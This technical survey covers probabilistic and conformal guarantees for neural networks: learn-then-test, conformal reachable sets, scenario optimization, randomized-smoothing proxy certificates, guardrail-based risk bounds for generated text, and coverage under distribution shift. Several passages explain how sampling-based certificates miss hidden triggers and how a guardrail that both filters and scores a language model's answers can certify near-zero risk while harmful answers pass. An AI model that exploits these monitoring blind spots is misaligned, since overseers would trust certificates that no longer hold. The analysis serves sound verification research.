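Some losses don't fall steadily as the setting changes. For example, when a program attaches several labels to a picture, the share of those labels that are wrong can rise or fall as it reports more of them. Learn-then-test can handle such a loss if the calibration examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs.

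1. Fix a list of $m$ settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, calculate the probability of a calibration loss at least as low as the one observed if the true average loss were just above $\alpha$. This is the setting's p-value.
3. Keep the settings with a p-value of at most $\delta/m$, where $\delta$ is now the allowed chance of error.

A setting whose true average loss is too high passes step 3 with probability at most $\delta/m$, so the chance that any of the $m$ settings passes wrongly is at most $\delta$. The user can pick whichever passing setting works best in practice. If none passes, the method gives no guarantee.

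Conformal risk control bounds the loss in expectation, and learn-then-test bounds it with a stated confidence. The table shows the effect of this difference when the loss is either a hit or a miss, the target miss rate is 10%, and there are 999 calibration examples.

| Guarantee | Calibration misses allowed |
|---|---|
| Miss rate of at most 10% on average over calibration sets | 99 |
| At most 10% with 95% confidence, one setting fixed in advance | 84 |
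| At most 10% with 95% confidence, ten settings tested | 75 for each setting |

A bound in expectation still allows a high miss rate for some calibration sets. For example, the average miss rate is 10% if one calibration set in five has a miss rate of 50% and the rest have none. With independent examples, the miss rate of split conformal prediction varies far less than this, as the Beta distribution shows, but that doesn't follow from the bound in expectation alone. Conversely, a miss rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence implies an average of at most 15%, since the miss rate for the remaining 5% of calibration sets cannot exceed 100%.

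A hospital that calibrates one program and uses it for years depends on a single calibration set, so it needs the bound that comes with a confidence level. A manufacturer that calibrates thousands of devices separately, each on its own data, can rely on the average across the fleet, although some customers will own devices that miss more often than average.

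## Conformal and sampling bounds in place of a verifier

The hospital and the manufacturer calibrate on examples they have collected. An engineer checking a network can instead generate examples by sampling inputs from a region and running the network on each. The conformal threshold then encloses most of the network's outputs on that region. If the enclosure contains no unsafe output, it can replace the output bounds that a verifier would compute.

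### Enclosing the outputs

1. Choose a region of inputs, a distribution over it, and a score that grows with an output's distance from a fixed centre.
2. Draw $m$ inputs, run the network on them, and sort the scores of the outputs.
3. Use the score at rank $\ell$ as the threshold. The outputs that score no higher form the *conformal reachable set*, $R$.
4. Check whether $R$ contains an unsafe output.

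Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the guarantee for a network $f$ with two probabilities, one inside the other. Written with binomial terms, it is

$$P\Big[P\big(f(x)\in R\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{i=0}^{m-\ell}\binom{m}{i}\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-i}.$$

The inner probability is over a new input $x$ from the chosen distribution, and the outer one is over the $m$ calibration inputs. With 8,000 calibration inputs and the second-largest score as the threshold, $R$ contains at least 99.9% of outputs, with 99.7% confidence. A verifier's reachable set contains $f(x)$ for every $x$ in the region, whatever the input distribution.

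For the toy classifier with two sensors, suppose we draw 999 readings uniformly at random from the unit square and use the alarm score as the conformal score. The 990th smallest score is typically about 0.98, so the enclosure runs from 0 to 0.98, below the alarm threshold of 0.999. At least 99% of uniformly distributed readings do give "normal", but every reading on the edge $x_1 = 1$ sets off the alarm, and a verifier would have found one.

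### Failures that 8,000 draws miss

The difference grows with the number of inputs. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph can rise or fall by up to one brightness level, and the network's output is the sum of these changes. If the changes are independent and uniformly distributed, they mostly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of 224 levels. A conformal set from 8,000 draws would extend to about 820 levels on either side of zero. The allowed changes can push the sum as far as 150,528 in either direction, so the set covers about half a percent of the true range.

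Now suppose the network fails when the sum exceeds 1,000. A random change causes a failure about four times in a million, so 8,000 draws contain no failure 97% of the time. But an attacker can cause a failure by raising every value by just 1/150 of a level. The 99.9% claim is still true because it covers only random changes.

Sampling from a distribution that also brightens whole images would expose this failure, but only because the engineer guessed the right direction to test, and nobody could guess the direction of a hidden trigger.

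### Millions of outputs at once

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel of an image. Certifying each pixel of a 720 by 960 street scene separately creates 691,200 chances of error. To keep the total probability of error below 0.3%, each certificate would need an error probability of about 4 in a billion.

A conformal set avoids this by giving the whole output one score, such as the largest deviation of any output value, with each deviation scaled by that value's typical spread. One threshold on this score then bounds all the values together. The resulting box is often much too large because it allows every value to be at its extreme at the same time.

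Hashemi and colleagues shrink the enclosure by first running the network on 4,000 random inputs and taking the convex hull of the outputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. They then solve a linear program to match each later output to the closest point of the hull. The conformal step bounds only the remaining errors, which are much smaller than the outputs, and the final set is the hull widened by those bounds. Since the linear program is too slow with millions of output values, they first compress the outputs to a few principal directions. A pixel counts as robust if the lowest score of its predicted class in this set is above the highest score of every other class.

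| Images | Parameters | Input values | Output values | Calibration runs | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Eye scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 2.1 million | 8.3 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 6.3 million | 2.5 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

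The reported confidence is 99.7% in every row, though the formula gives 99.9% for Cityscapes, the last row, which uses the plain box. An earlier version of the method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and ran a verifier on the imitation, but the verifier ran out of time or memory on changes with this many dimensions.

Hashemi and colleagues call the altered images adversarial but draw them at random. In one experiment they choose bright pixels at random and darken each by a random amount. They define a robust pixel as one whose label no allowed change can alter, but the method does not establish this. It supports the weaker claim that the labels of the pixels it marks as robust all stay the same under at least 99.9% of random changes to one particular image.

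An engineer can also support that claim more simply, by using the first 4,000 runs to pick the pixels whose labels never came close to changing, then counting how many of 8,000 fresh runs change any of those labels. If at most one does, the binomial formula gives the same 99.9% with the same confidence. The conformal set is more useful when the engineer needs bounds on the output values themselves, for example to pass them to another component.

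### The same threshold from an optimisation problem

Control engineers have a sampling method of their own, called scenario optimization. Suppose an engineer wants the smallest number $g$ that a cost $f(h)$ exceeds in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of conditions $h$, such as wind speeds. The engineer draws $N$ conditions, discards the $k$ most costly, and takes the smallest $g$ that satisfies the rest. By a 2011 theorem of Campi and Garatti, $g$ meets the requirement with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

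$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

When there is only one number to choose, the solution is the largest cost left after the discards. Lin and Bansal point out that split conformal prediction picks its threshold the same way. With 999 calibration scores and a 10% miss rate, discarding the 99 largest makes the 900th smallest the threshold. They prove that, with one number to choose, the two methods give the same bound for a fixed calibration set. The equivalence needs independent draws, so it doesn't extend to the average coverage that conformal prediction guarantees under exchangeability alone.

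Allowing discards matters in practice. Lin and Bansal studied three simulated cars that must avoid one another. The system has nine dimensions, a position in the plane and a heading for each car. Exact methods solve an equation on a grid of states and become impractical beyond about five dimensions, so they trained a neural network to learn which starting states are safe. They then drew 3,684,118 states from a region that the network marks as safe and simulated the learned controller from each, which produced 731 collisions. With 90% confidence, the formula then gives that at least 99.979% of the states in the region are safe, or 99.974% if $\beta$ is $10^{-16}$.

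An earlier version of the method accepted only regions with no collisions in the sample. Lowering the required safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified region from 0.56 to 0.81. An engineer who tries many regions on the same sample and keeps the best must divide $\beta$ among them, as in learn-then-test. This correction matters little at $\beta = 10^{-16}$, since testing a thousand regions at that level gives a total error probability of at most $10^{-13}$.

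The certified figure is an average over starting states. Learning errors may cluster in some of those states, and Lin and Bansal suspect that the network is least accurate when one car is between the other two. Cars that often start that way could collide far more than 0.03% of the time.

If the collision rate in a region is too high, the network is retrained on simulated outcomes, with most of the weight on states it wrongly marked as safe. For a rocket that has to land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network gave no region that met a 99.99% requirement. After retraining, a region with a volume of 0.19 was certified.

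### A camera inside a control loop

A car that steers by camera is harder to simulate, because nobody has an exact model of what the camera will see. Its mechanics, on the other hand, are well understood. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, sample the first part and prove the second. They write the system as

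$$x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\qquad y_k=g(x_k)+v_k,\qquad u_k=h(y_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the car's state at step $k$, $y_k$ is the perception network's estimate of part of that state, such as the car's position in the lane, and $h$ is the controller that turns the estimate into a command $u_k$. The perception error $v_k$ captures everything that is hard to model about the images, yet has only a few dimensions. Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to bound $v_k$. Reachability analysis, which computes sets guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach, then propagates all errors within those bounds through the known equations.

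The bounds have to hold at every step of a run. If a run has 100 steps and the total error probability is 5%, the simplest approach allows 0.05% per step. Getting a finite threshold then requires at least 1,999 recorded runs, compared with 19 for a single step at 5%, and the bounds are wide. Because the reachable set grows with each step, wide bounds soon make it useless. Other methods weight each time step and compute one score for the whole run.

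Geng and colleagues argue that the error often depends more on the state than on time. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, and a laser scanner may lose reflections at certain angles to a wall. They therefore divide the states into regions, each with its own error bound and share of the error probability, and use a genetic algorithm to find the division that gives the tightest bounds. When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the program splits it into branches, then merges branches that overlap. They tested the method on a simulated car that uses images to climb out of a valley, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases the reachable sets were much smaller than with weights for each time step.

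With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the computed sets contain the system's state at every step of a new run. The proof covers every combination of errors within the bounds, but the probability is guaranteed only if new runs start from the same distribution of states as the recorded ones and use the same controller. A different controller would take the car to places where the camera may make different errors.

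### Checking the neighbourhood of sampled inputs

Another way to combine proof and sampling is to draw inputs at random and check a whole neighbourhood of each one. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) records the network's confidence in its answer for each sampled input and the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. It aims for a claim of the form "predictions with confidence at least $\kappa$ are stable up to distance $\rho$", for every $\kappa$ and $\rho$ at once.

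If the two numbers are plotted on a plane, the counterexamples to any such claim fill a quadrant, where confidence is at least $\kappa$ and distance is below $\rho$. A sample is called an $\varepsilon$-net if it has at least one point in every quadrant of probability $\varepsilon$ or more. An empty quadrant must then have a probability below $\varepsilon$. A random sample of size $s$ is an $\varepsilon$-net with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

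$$s\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon\ln 2}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+d\,\ln(2s)-\ln\big(1-e^{-s\varepsilon/8}\big)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the quadrants, which is 2. The number of input values does not appear, because the argument uses only the two recorded numbers. The local check still takes longer on larger networks.

Blohm and colleagues mostly used $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, which takes 989,534 images. A single pair $(\kappa, \rho)$ fixed in advance would need only about 53,000, so covering all pairs takes almost 19 times as many. If at least 1% of predictions reach confidence $\kappa$, an empty quadrant means that fewer than $10^{-4}/0.01 = 1\%$ of those predictions are less stable than claimed. If fewer than 1% reach $\kappa$, the method doesn't give this 1% bound and limits only how often a prediction is both that confident and unstable.

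The strength of the claim also depends on the method used to check each neighbourhood. With a tool that proves a lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure, the claim about each sampled input holds in the worst case. These tests used 31,635 images, with a weaker guarantee of 5% instead of 1%. The largest network had about 1.7 million parameters and took about four hours. For networks of up to 9.5 million parameters, an attack that follows the network's gradients replaced the proof. The attack can miss the nearest failure, so the result limits only how often this particular attack succeeds at short range, and a network with a hidden trigger could pass.

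Blohm and colleagues repeated the procedure 230 times on 40 networks and compared the results with 10,000 test images. In 211 runs the test images were consistent with the guarantee. Most of the 19 exceptions came from two networks, and the researchers suggest that the sampled images differed from the test images. They had sampled by adding noise to held-out photographs. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so a million samples must include many noisy copies of the same photographs, whereas the formula assumes independent draws from the true distribution.

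### Conformal sets for inputs that an attacker changes

An attacker who alters an input after calibration invalidates the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, because the altered input no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples. The clean input still does, so a robust version replaces the loss on each calibration example with the largest loss that any allowed change could cause. These worst-case losses are exchangeable with the worst-case loss on the new input, and the usual conformal argument therefore bounds the average worst-case loss. Coverage is still an average over inputs, but it holds for any allowed change to each of them.

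Finding the worst-case loss is a verification problem for every calibration example. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, avoid it with a method from their earlier work, which adds Gaussian noise once to each calibration example and once to the new input. If the noisy version of a clean input causes an error with probability $p$, the smoothing theorem limits that probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r/\sigma)$ after any change of length $r$. This function of $p$ is concave, so the same limit applies to the average error rate over all inputs. To keep that average below $\alpha$ under attack, it is enough to calibrate the noisy examples to the stricter rate

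$$\alpha' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma\big).$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the stricter rate is 1.6% for changes of length 0.25 and 0.08% for changes of length 0.75. At 0.08%, the method needs about 1,200 calibration examples to return anything useful.

### One run in place of 2,000

Zargarbashi and colleagues use this result to reduce the number of network runs in randomized smoothing. Their smoothing procedure runs the network on 50 noisy copies of an input to choose the label, and on 1,950 more to certify it. A *proxy certificate* replaces those 1,950 runs with a single run on one more noisy copy, and accepts the label if the network gives it a probability above a threshold $\lambda$.

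The method sets $\lambda$ by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled examples. If an example passes, no allowed change can alter its label, so the proxy cannot wrongly approve it. The method then counts the other examples that the proxy approves and chooses the lowest $\lambda$ that keeps their share, with the usual conformal correction, below $\alpha'$. On average, the proxy will approve a label that the attacker has changed for at most 5% of future inputs.

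The table shows their results for an image classifier with 1,000 classes and $\sigma = 0.5$. The second column gives $\alpha'$, calculated from the formula.

| Length of change | Stricter rate | Approved by full certificate | Approved by proxy | Approved by proxy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |
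| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | none | none |

The proxy approves nothing at a length of 0.75 because the calibration sets had at most 500 examples. With a larger image model, using 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration example raised the share approved at that length from zero to 38.9%. The full certificate approved 59.8%.

The total per input falls from 2,000 runs to 51, of which 50 are for choosing the label. Calibrating on 500 examples takes about a million runs, roughly the number saved over the next 500 inputs. A variant with fewer runs uses one noisy copy for both the label and the approval, but the label is then random. The full certificate can also be run whenever the proxy does not approve an input. At length 0.14, this takes 829 runs on average and approves slightly more inputs than the full certificate alone, because the proxy approves some that the certificate does not.

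In exchange, the user loses the guarantee for each input. The 5% limit is a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of them, up to one approval in eleven could be false. The measured rates are lower, and the last column overstates the errors, since the full certificate also rejects some inputs whose labels are stable. The limit holds only if the attacker cannot choose the clean input. Someone who finds one photograph that the proxy wrongly approves can submit it repeatedly, whereas full smoothing has only a small, known probability of falsely certifying any given photograph. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large data sets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

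The method also works on text. For a news classifier, 89.3% of articles passed the full certificate for the insertion of one token, and 70.7% passed the proxy. With three insertions, these rates fell to 61.8% and 23.9%.

### Generated text and its judge

For text that a language model writes, the loss has to measure harm, and usually another model measures it. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, define the risk of an answer as 1 minus the probability that a guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, gives to "safe". They draw $N$ prompts, generate an answer to each, and compute the average risk $\hat R$. Their upper limit on the true average is the smaller of two bounds. One of them is the value $b > \hat R$ that solves

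$$\hat R\ln\frac{\hat R}{b}+(1-\hat R)\ln\frac{1-\hat R}{1-b}=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N},$$

and the other comes from the binomial distribution. If 500 prompts give an average risk of 5%, the true average is below about 7.5% with 95% confidence.

Kang and colleagues state their theorem as a bound on the risk of each answer, but their proof bounds only the average risk over prompts. An average risk of 7.5% could mean that every answer has a 7.5% risk of being harmful, or that 7.5% of answers are certainly harmful and the rest are harmless.

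They also steer the model with a guardrail that checks the text so far after each sentence or similar unit. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the unit and generates it again. On two collections of harmful requests, with added text optimised to break the model's safeguards, this gave a lower average risk than the other methods they tested. It took about 7 seconds per answer, while generating ten answers and keeping the safest took more than 40.

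Kang and colleagues claim to prove that this procedure produces the same distribution as the original model restricted to answers the guardrail accepts, but that isn't true in general. Suppose a model begins with sentence A or sentence B equally often, and an acceptable second sentence follows A only 1% of the time but always follows B. Among the original model's acceptable answers, about 1% begin with A. If the program redraws only the second sentence, half of the accepted answers begin with A. The risk bound is unaffected, because it depends only on the answers the procedure outputs.

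A more serious problem is that the same guardrail both steers the answers and scores them. Suppose 30% of the original answers are harmful and the guardrail catches 90% of them, with no false alarms. After the program replaces every answer it catches, about 4% of the remaining answers are harmful, and the guardrail rates all of them as safe. The certified limit could then be close to zero, and drawing more prompts would only bring it closer. Using a different guardrail for scoring helps only if it catches harmful answers that the first one misses.

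Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the quality and coverage of the guardrail. Reviewers could check for harmful answers that the guardrail misses by reading a random sample of the answers it lets through. If they found none in a sample of 300, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of released answers are harmful, for prompts from the same source.

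## When deployment inputs differ from the assumed distribution

If a model gives harmless answers to 300 sampled prompts, this limits its estimated rate of harmful answers only for prompts from the same source. Most guarantees based on sampled inputs have a similar condition, and deployment often violates it, for example when new users arrive or an operator replaces a camera. Any difference between the input distribution a guarantee assumes and the deployment distribution is called a *distribution shift*.

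A randomized smoothing certificate for a single input remains valid when the input distribution shifts, because its proof does not depend on that distribution. However, the procedure may certify a smaller share of inputs. For example, a network trained without pictures of snow may classify noisy copies of a snowy street image inconsistently, and the procedure then abstains or certifies a smaller radius.

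Failure probabilities and conformal coverage may not hold after the input distribution shifts. Lindemann and colleagues advise engineers to check whether the assumed distribution comes from the problem or whether someone constructed it to have something to sample from. If someone constructed it, for example by drawing uniformly from all allowed inputs, deployment inputs probably won't follow it, even on the first day.

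### How far a rare failure rate can rise

Let $P$ be the tested distribution with density $f$, let $Q$ be the deployment distribution with density $g$, and let $F$ be the failure set. The *total-variation distance* between them is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q)=\int \max\big(g(x)-f(x),\,0\big)\,dx.$$

It limits the change in the failure probability, because

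$$Q(F)-P(F)=\int_F \big(g(x)-f(x)\big)\,dx\ \le\ \int \max\big(g(x)-f(x),\,0\big)\,dx = d_{TV}(P,Q).$$

The same argument applies to the set of examples that a fixed conformal threshold misses. If the distance is 0.02, 90% coverage can fall to 88% at worst, which many users could accept.

The bound is far less useful for rare failures. Suppose the tested failure rate is $10^{-6}$. In deployment, 99.9% of inputs still follow the tested distribution, but 0.1% come from a new source on which the network fails 10% of the time. The true failure rate is then about $0.001 \times 0.1 = 10^{-4}$, a hundred times the tested rate. The total-variation distance can be as large as $10^{-3}$, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about $10^{-3}$, and would be even if the tested rate were zero. To keep the bound near $10^{-6}$, the distance has to be near $10^{-6}$, which means only about one input in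 a million can come from a source missing from the tests.

A limit on the density ratio gives a much better result. If $g(x) \le C f(x)$ for every input, then

$$Q(F)=\int_F g(x)\,dx\ \le\ C\int_F f(x)\,dx = C\,P(F),$$

so the failure rate grows by at most a factor of $C$. Suppose the tests had included the troublesome source as one input in 100,000. With a 10% failure rate, that source would account for the whole tested rate of $10^{-6}$. In deployment it makes up one input in 1,000, so the density ratio is 100 and the limit is $10^{-4}$, which is exactly the true rate.

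Other measures of shift fall in between. The chi-square divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of $(g/f-1)^2$ over the tested distribution. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a shift with divergence $\chi^2$ adds at most $\sqrt{\chi^2\,p(1-p)}$ to a failure probability of $p$. The table compares the three limits for this example, in which the true rate in deployment is $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$.

| Known fact about the shift | Limit on the failure rate | Value |
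|---|---|---|
| Density ratio is at most 100 | $100\,p$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Chi-square divergence is 0.098 | $p+\sqrt{\chi^2 p(1-p)}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Total-variation distance is 0.00099 | $p+d_{TV}$ | $9.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The density-ratio limit requires the tests to include every kind of deployment input at no less than $1/C$ of its frequency in deployment, which is hard to meet in high dimension. Suppose an engineer tests on uniform draws, but deployment inputs are uniform over only half the range of each input value. The density ratio is then 2 for each value, which multiplies to 32 for an aircraft network with five inputs and about $10^{925}$ for a small colour image. No realistic number of failure-free tests could compensate for a ratio that large.

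### Measured losses of coverage

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment. Lee trained eight kinds of classifier, each predicting one field of a supply-chain record, on records from before February 2020. Lee then calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020 and measured coverage on the other half and on all later records. The target coverage was 90%, and the coverage figures are averages over 50 models per task.

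| Field | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
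| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The calibration sets had at least 35,000 records, so sampling error cannot explain the losses in coverage. The sales group classifier was already below target in the first period. Lee attributes this shortfall to the large number of possible answers, but the proof by ranks holds for any number of answers. A more likely cause is that the two halves of the period were not exchangeable, since Lee calibrated on the earlier half and measured coverage on the later half.

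The classifiers for sales group and shipping condition relied mainly on the sales document number, and the training and test records share only about 2% of these numbers. A careful engineer might have removed that field. The field cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Lee repeated the exercise with records from 2018 and 2019 and found losses 6 to 143 times smaller.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares methods on seven engineering data sets at three levels of shift. With no shift, the four conformal methods had coverage of at least 94.6% on every data set, close to the target. Coverage fell under a mild shift and fell sharply under a severe one. Under the severe shift, only a method that can decline to answer still met its target, and only on the points it answered.

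*KMM-CP* (2026) tests ordinary conformal prediction on molecules, with coverage targets from 50% to 90%. When the test molecules were a random sample, actual coverage missed the target by an average of 0.4 percentage points for HIV activity and 3.5 points for passage into the brain. When they had different chemical structures from the calibration molecules, the average gaps were 18 and 46 points. These gaps count both overcoverage and undercoverage, but the targets average 70%, so coverage can exceed them by at most 30 points on average. The 46-point gap must therefore include severe undercoverage.

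Coverage often falls by less than the worst case. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics problems with a coverage target of 88%, then tested it on increasingly different questions, up to graduate-level science. Coverage stayed well above the total-variation limit throughout. These results do not make it any safer to assume that the next shift will be as mild.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

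Conformal prediction can correct for a change in the inputs if the engineer knows how they have changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) covers *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of correct answers for any given input stays the same. Let $w(x) = g(x)/f(x)$ be the density ratio.

Take the calibration examples together with the new one, and imagine forgetting which is new. Without a shift, each of the $n+1$ examples is equally likely to be the new one. With a shift, an input twice as common in deployment is twice as likely, so the probability for example $i$ is

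$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{w(x_1)+\dots+w(x_{n+1})}.$$

The method sorts the calibration scores, adds up their probabilities from the smallest score, and sets the threshold where the sum reaches $1-\alpha$. The new example's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. Coverage in deployment is then at least $1-\alpha$.

For example, suppose 90% of the calibration photographs show daytime scenes and 10% show night scenes, while deployment has equal numbers of each. An ordinary 90% threshold might miss 7% of the correct answers by day and 37% at night, which gives 22% in deployment. The weights are 0.56 for a day photograph and 5 for a night photograph, and the weighted threshold restores the 90%. The price is a smaller effective sample size, for which Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard approximation,

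$$\hat n = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

For 1,000 calibration photographs it gives 360, so actual coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, each with five input values. They used 5,000 random splits of the data and created the shift by resampling the test data. The shift reduced the average coverage of ordinary conformal prediction from 90.2% to 82.2%, and using the true weights raised it to 90.8%. Because the true weights are unknown in practice, the researchers also estimated them by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability $\hat p$ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is proportional to $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. Estimating the weights this way needs no correct answers for the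 deployment inputs, and average coverage was 91.0%.

Suppose the inputs are independent normal variables, and deployment shifts the mean of each by a tenth of a standard deviation. With five inputs, this reduces the effective sample size by about 5%. With the 3,072 values of a small colour image, the average squared weight is $e^{30.72}$, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$. A typical deployment image then has a weight of several million, while the largest weight among 1,000 calibration images is around 13. The new image has nearly all of the total weight, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer.

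Sets of this size are at least valid, but errors in estimated weights can be harder to notice. One of the classifiers in the wing experiment sometimes gave an input probability 1 of coming from deployment, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99. The cap keeps the sets small by understating the weight of unfamiliar inputs, which the coverage proof does not allow for.

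The problem is manageable if the shift acts through a few known variables. In one example, a person's ancestry affects thousands of genetic measurements, which in turn affect life expectancy. If only the mix of ancestries changes, the weights depend on ancestry alone, but relying on this requires knowing that nothing else changed.

### Inputs that drift over time

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, need no density ratio. The user fixes a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, for instance giving recent examples more. The loss of coverage is then at most

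$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i},$$

where $Z$ is the whole sequence of examples including the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence after example $i$ and the new example trade places. If the examples are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the weights do no harm. For independent examples, $d_{TV}(Z,Z^i)$ is at most $2d - d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new one.

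Suppose the distribution drifts by a total-variation distance of at most 0.001 from one example to the next. With 999 equally weighted calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage could fall by up to 67 points, which leaves a guarantee of 23%. If each example instead has 0.95 times the weight of the next more recent one, the maximum loss of coverage is 3.7 points and the guarantee is 86%, but the calibration set is then equivalent to about 39 equally weighted examples. On records of Australian electricity use, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same weighting approach to bounds on an average loss, such as the share of a tumour that a program misses.

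Recent examples help only if the change is gradual. After an abrupt change, all the calibration examples are equally out of date, so no weighting of them reduces the bound.

The proof also holds with a smaller distance, measured between the sequences of scores instead of the sequences of examples. This helps in high dimension, where pictures from a new camera may differ from the old ones so consistently that the distance between the two sets of images is almost 1. If the difference doesn't affect the network's errors, the scores have the same distribution as before and the guarantee does not weaken. Lee's sales office classifier fits this pattern. Its coverage did not change, even though another classifier could tell the old records from the new ones more than 99.9% of the time, which puts the total-variation distance at about 0.998 or more.

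Computing scores normally requires the correct labels, which are often missing for recent inputs. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses unlabelled deployment data to compare score distributions and bound the lost coverage. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on deployment inputs using the classifier's own predictions as labels. They derive a lower bound on coverage by assuming that the features of each class have moved by a bounded distance. In their image tests, the method recovered part of the lost coverage but produced larger prediction sets.

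If the correct answer becomes known after each prediction, the method can adjust as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed such a rule in 2021. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the miss rate used for prediction $t$, and $\text{err}_t$ equal to 1 if the set misses and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and makes the next set larger, while a hit makes it slightly smaller. Once $\alpha_t$ is below zero, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\gamma$. Summing the updates over $T$ predictions shows that the miss rate exceeds $\alpha$ by at most $(\alpha_1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the miss rate over the first 1,000 predictions is at most 11.1%. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one that an opponent chooses.

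The rule controls only that average. With the same settings, a sudden shift can cause 12 misses in a row before the sets become large enough to contain every possible answer. After a long easy period, $\alpha_t$ is higher and the run of misses can be longer. When Lee applied the method to the three worst tasks, coverage rose by 48 to 72 percentage points. The sets for shipping condition contained about 30% of the 45 possible answers, and those for sales group contained 74% to 89% of the 459. The method is also unsuitable for failures that must never happen, because it reacts only after they occur.

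### Guarantees for every distribution near the tested one

An engineer who can't describe the distribution shift can choose a set of distributions and ask for a guarantee that holds for all of them. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) states the verification problem this way, with sensor noise of unknown distribution as an example. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, bounds the average loss for every distribution within a stated distance of the training distribution. His method runs the network without examining its internals, so it works on large image and language models.

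The choice of distance determines which shifts count as small. The total-variation and chi-square distances are *f-divergences*, which depend only on the density ratio between the two distributions. They ignore how similar two inputs are, so a slight blur on every photograph counts as a very large shift. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far inputs have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other, so the same blur counts as a small shift.

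If every reading of the toy classifier moves by 0.001 towards its failing edge, the failure rate rises from 0.05% to 0.15%. But a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 limits only the average movement. Most readings could stay where they are while those within 0.045 of the failing strip move into it, and the failure rate would then be about 4.5%. In general, suppose the network fails when its score $s$ is at least zero and the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then for any margin $m > 0$ and Wasserstein distance $\rho$,

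$$Q(s \ge 0)\ \le\ P(s \ge -m) + \frac{L\rho}{m}.$$

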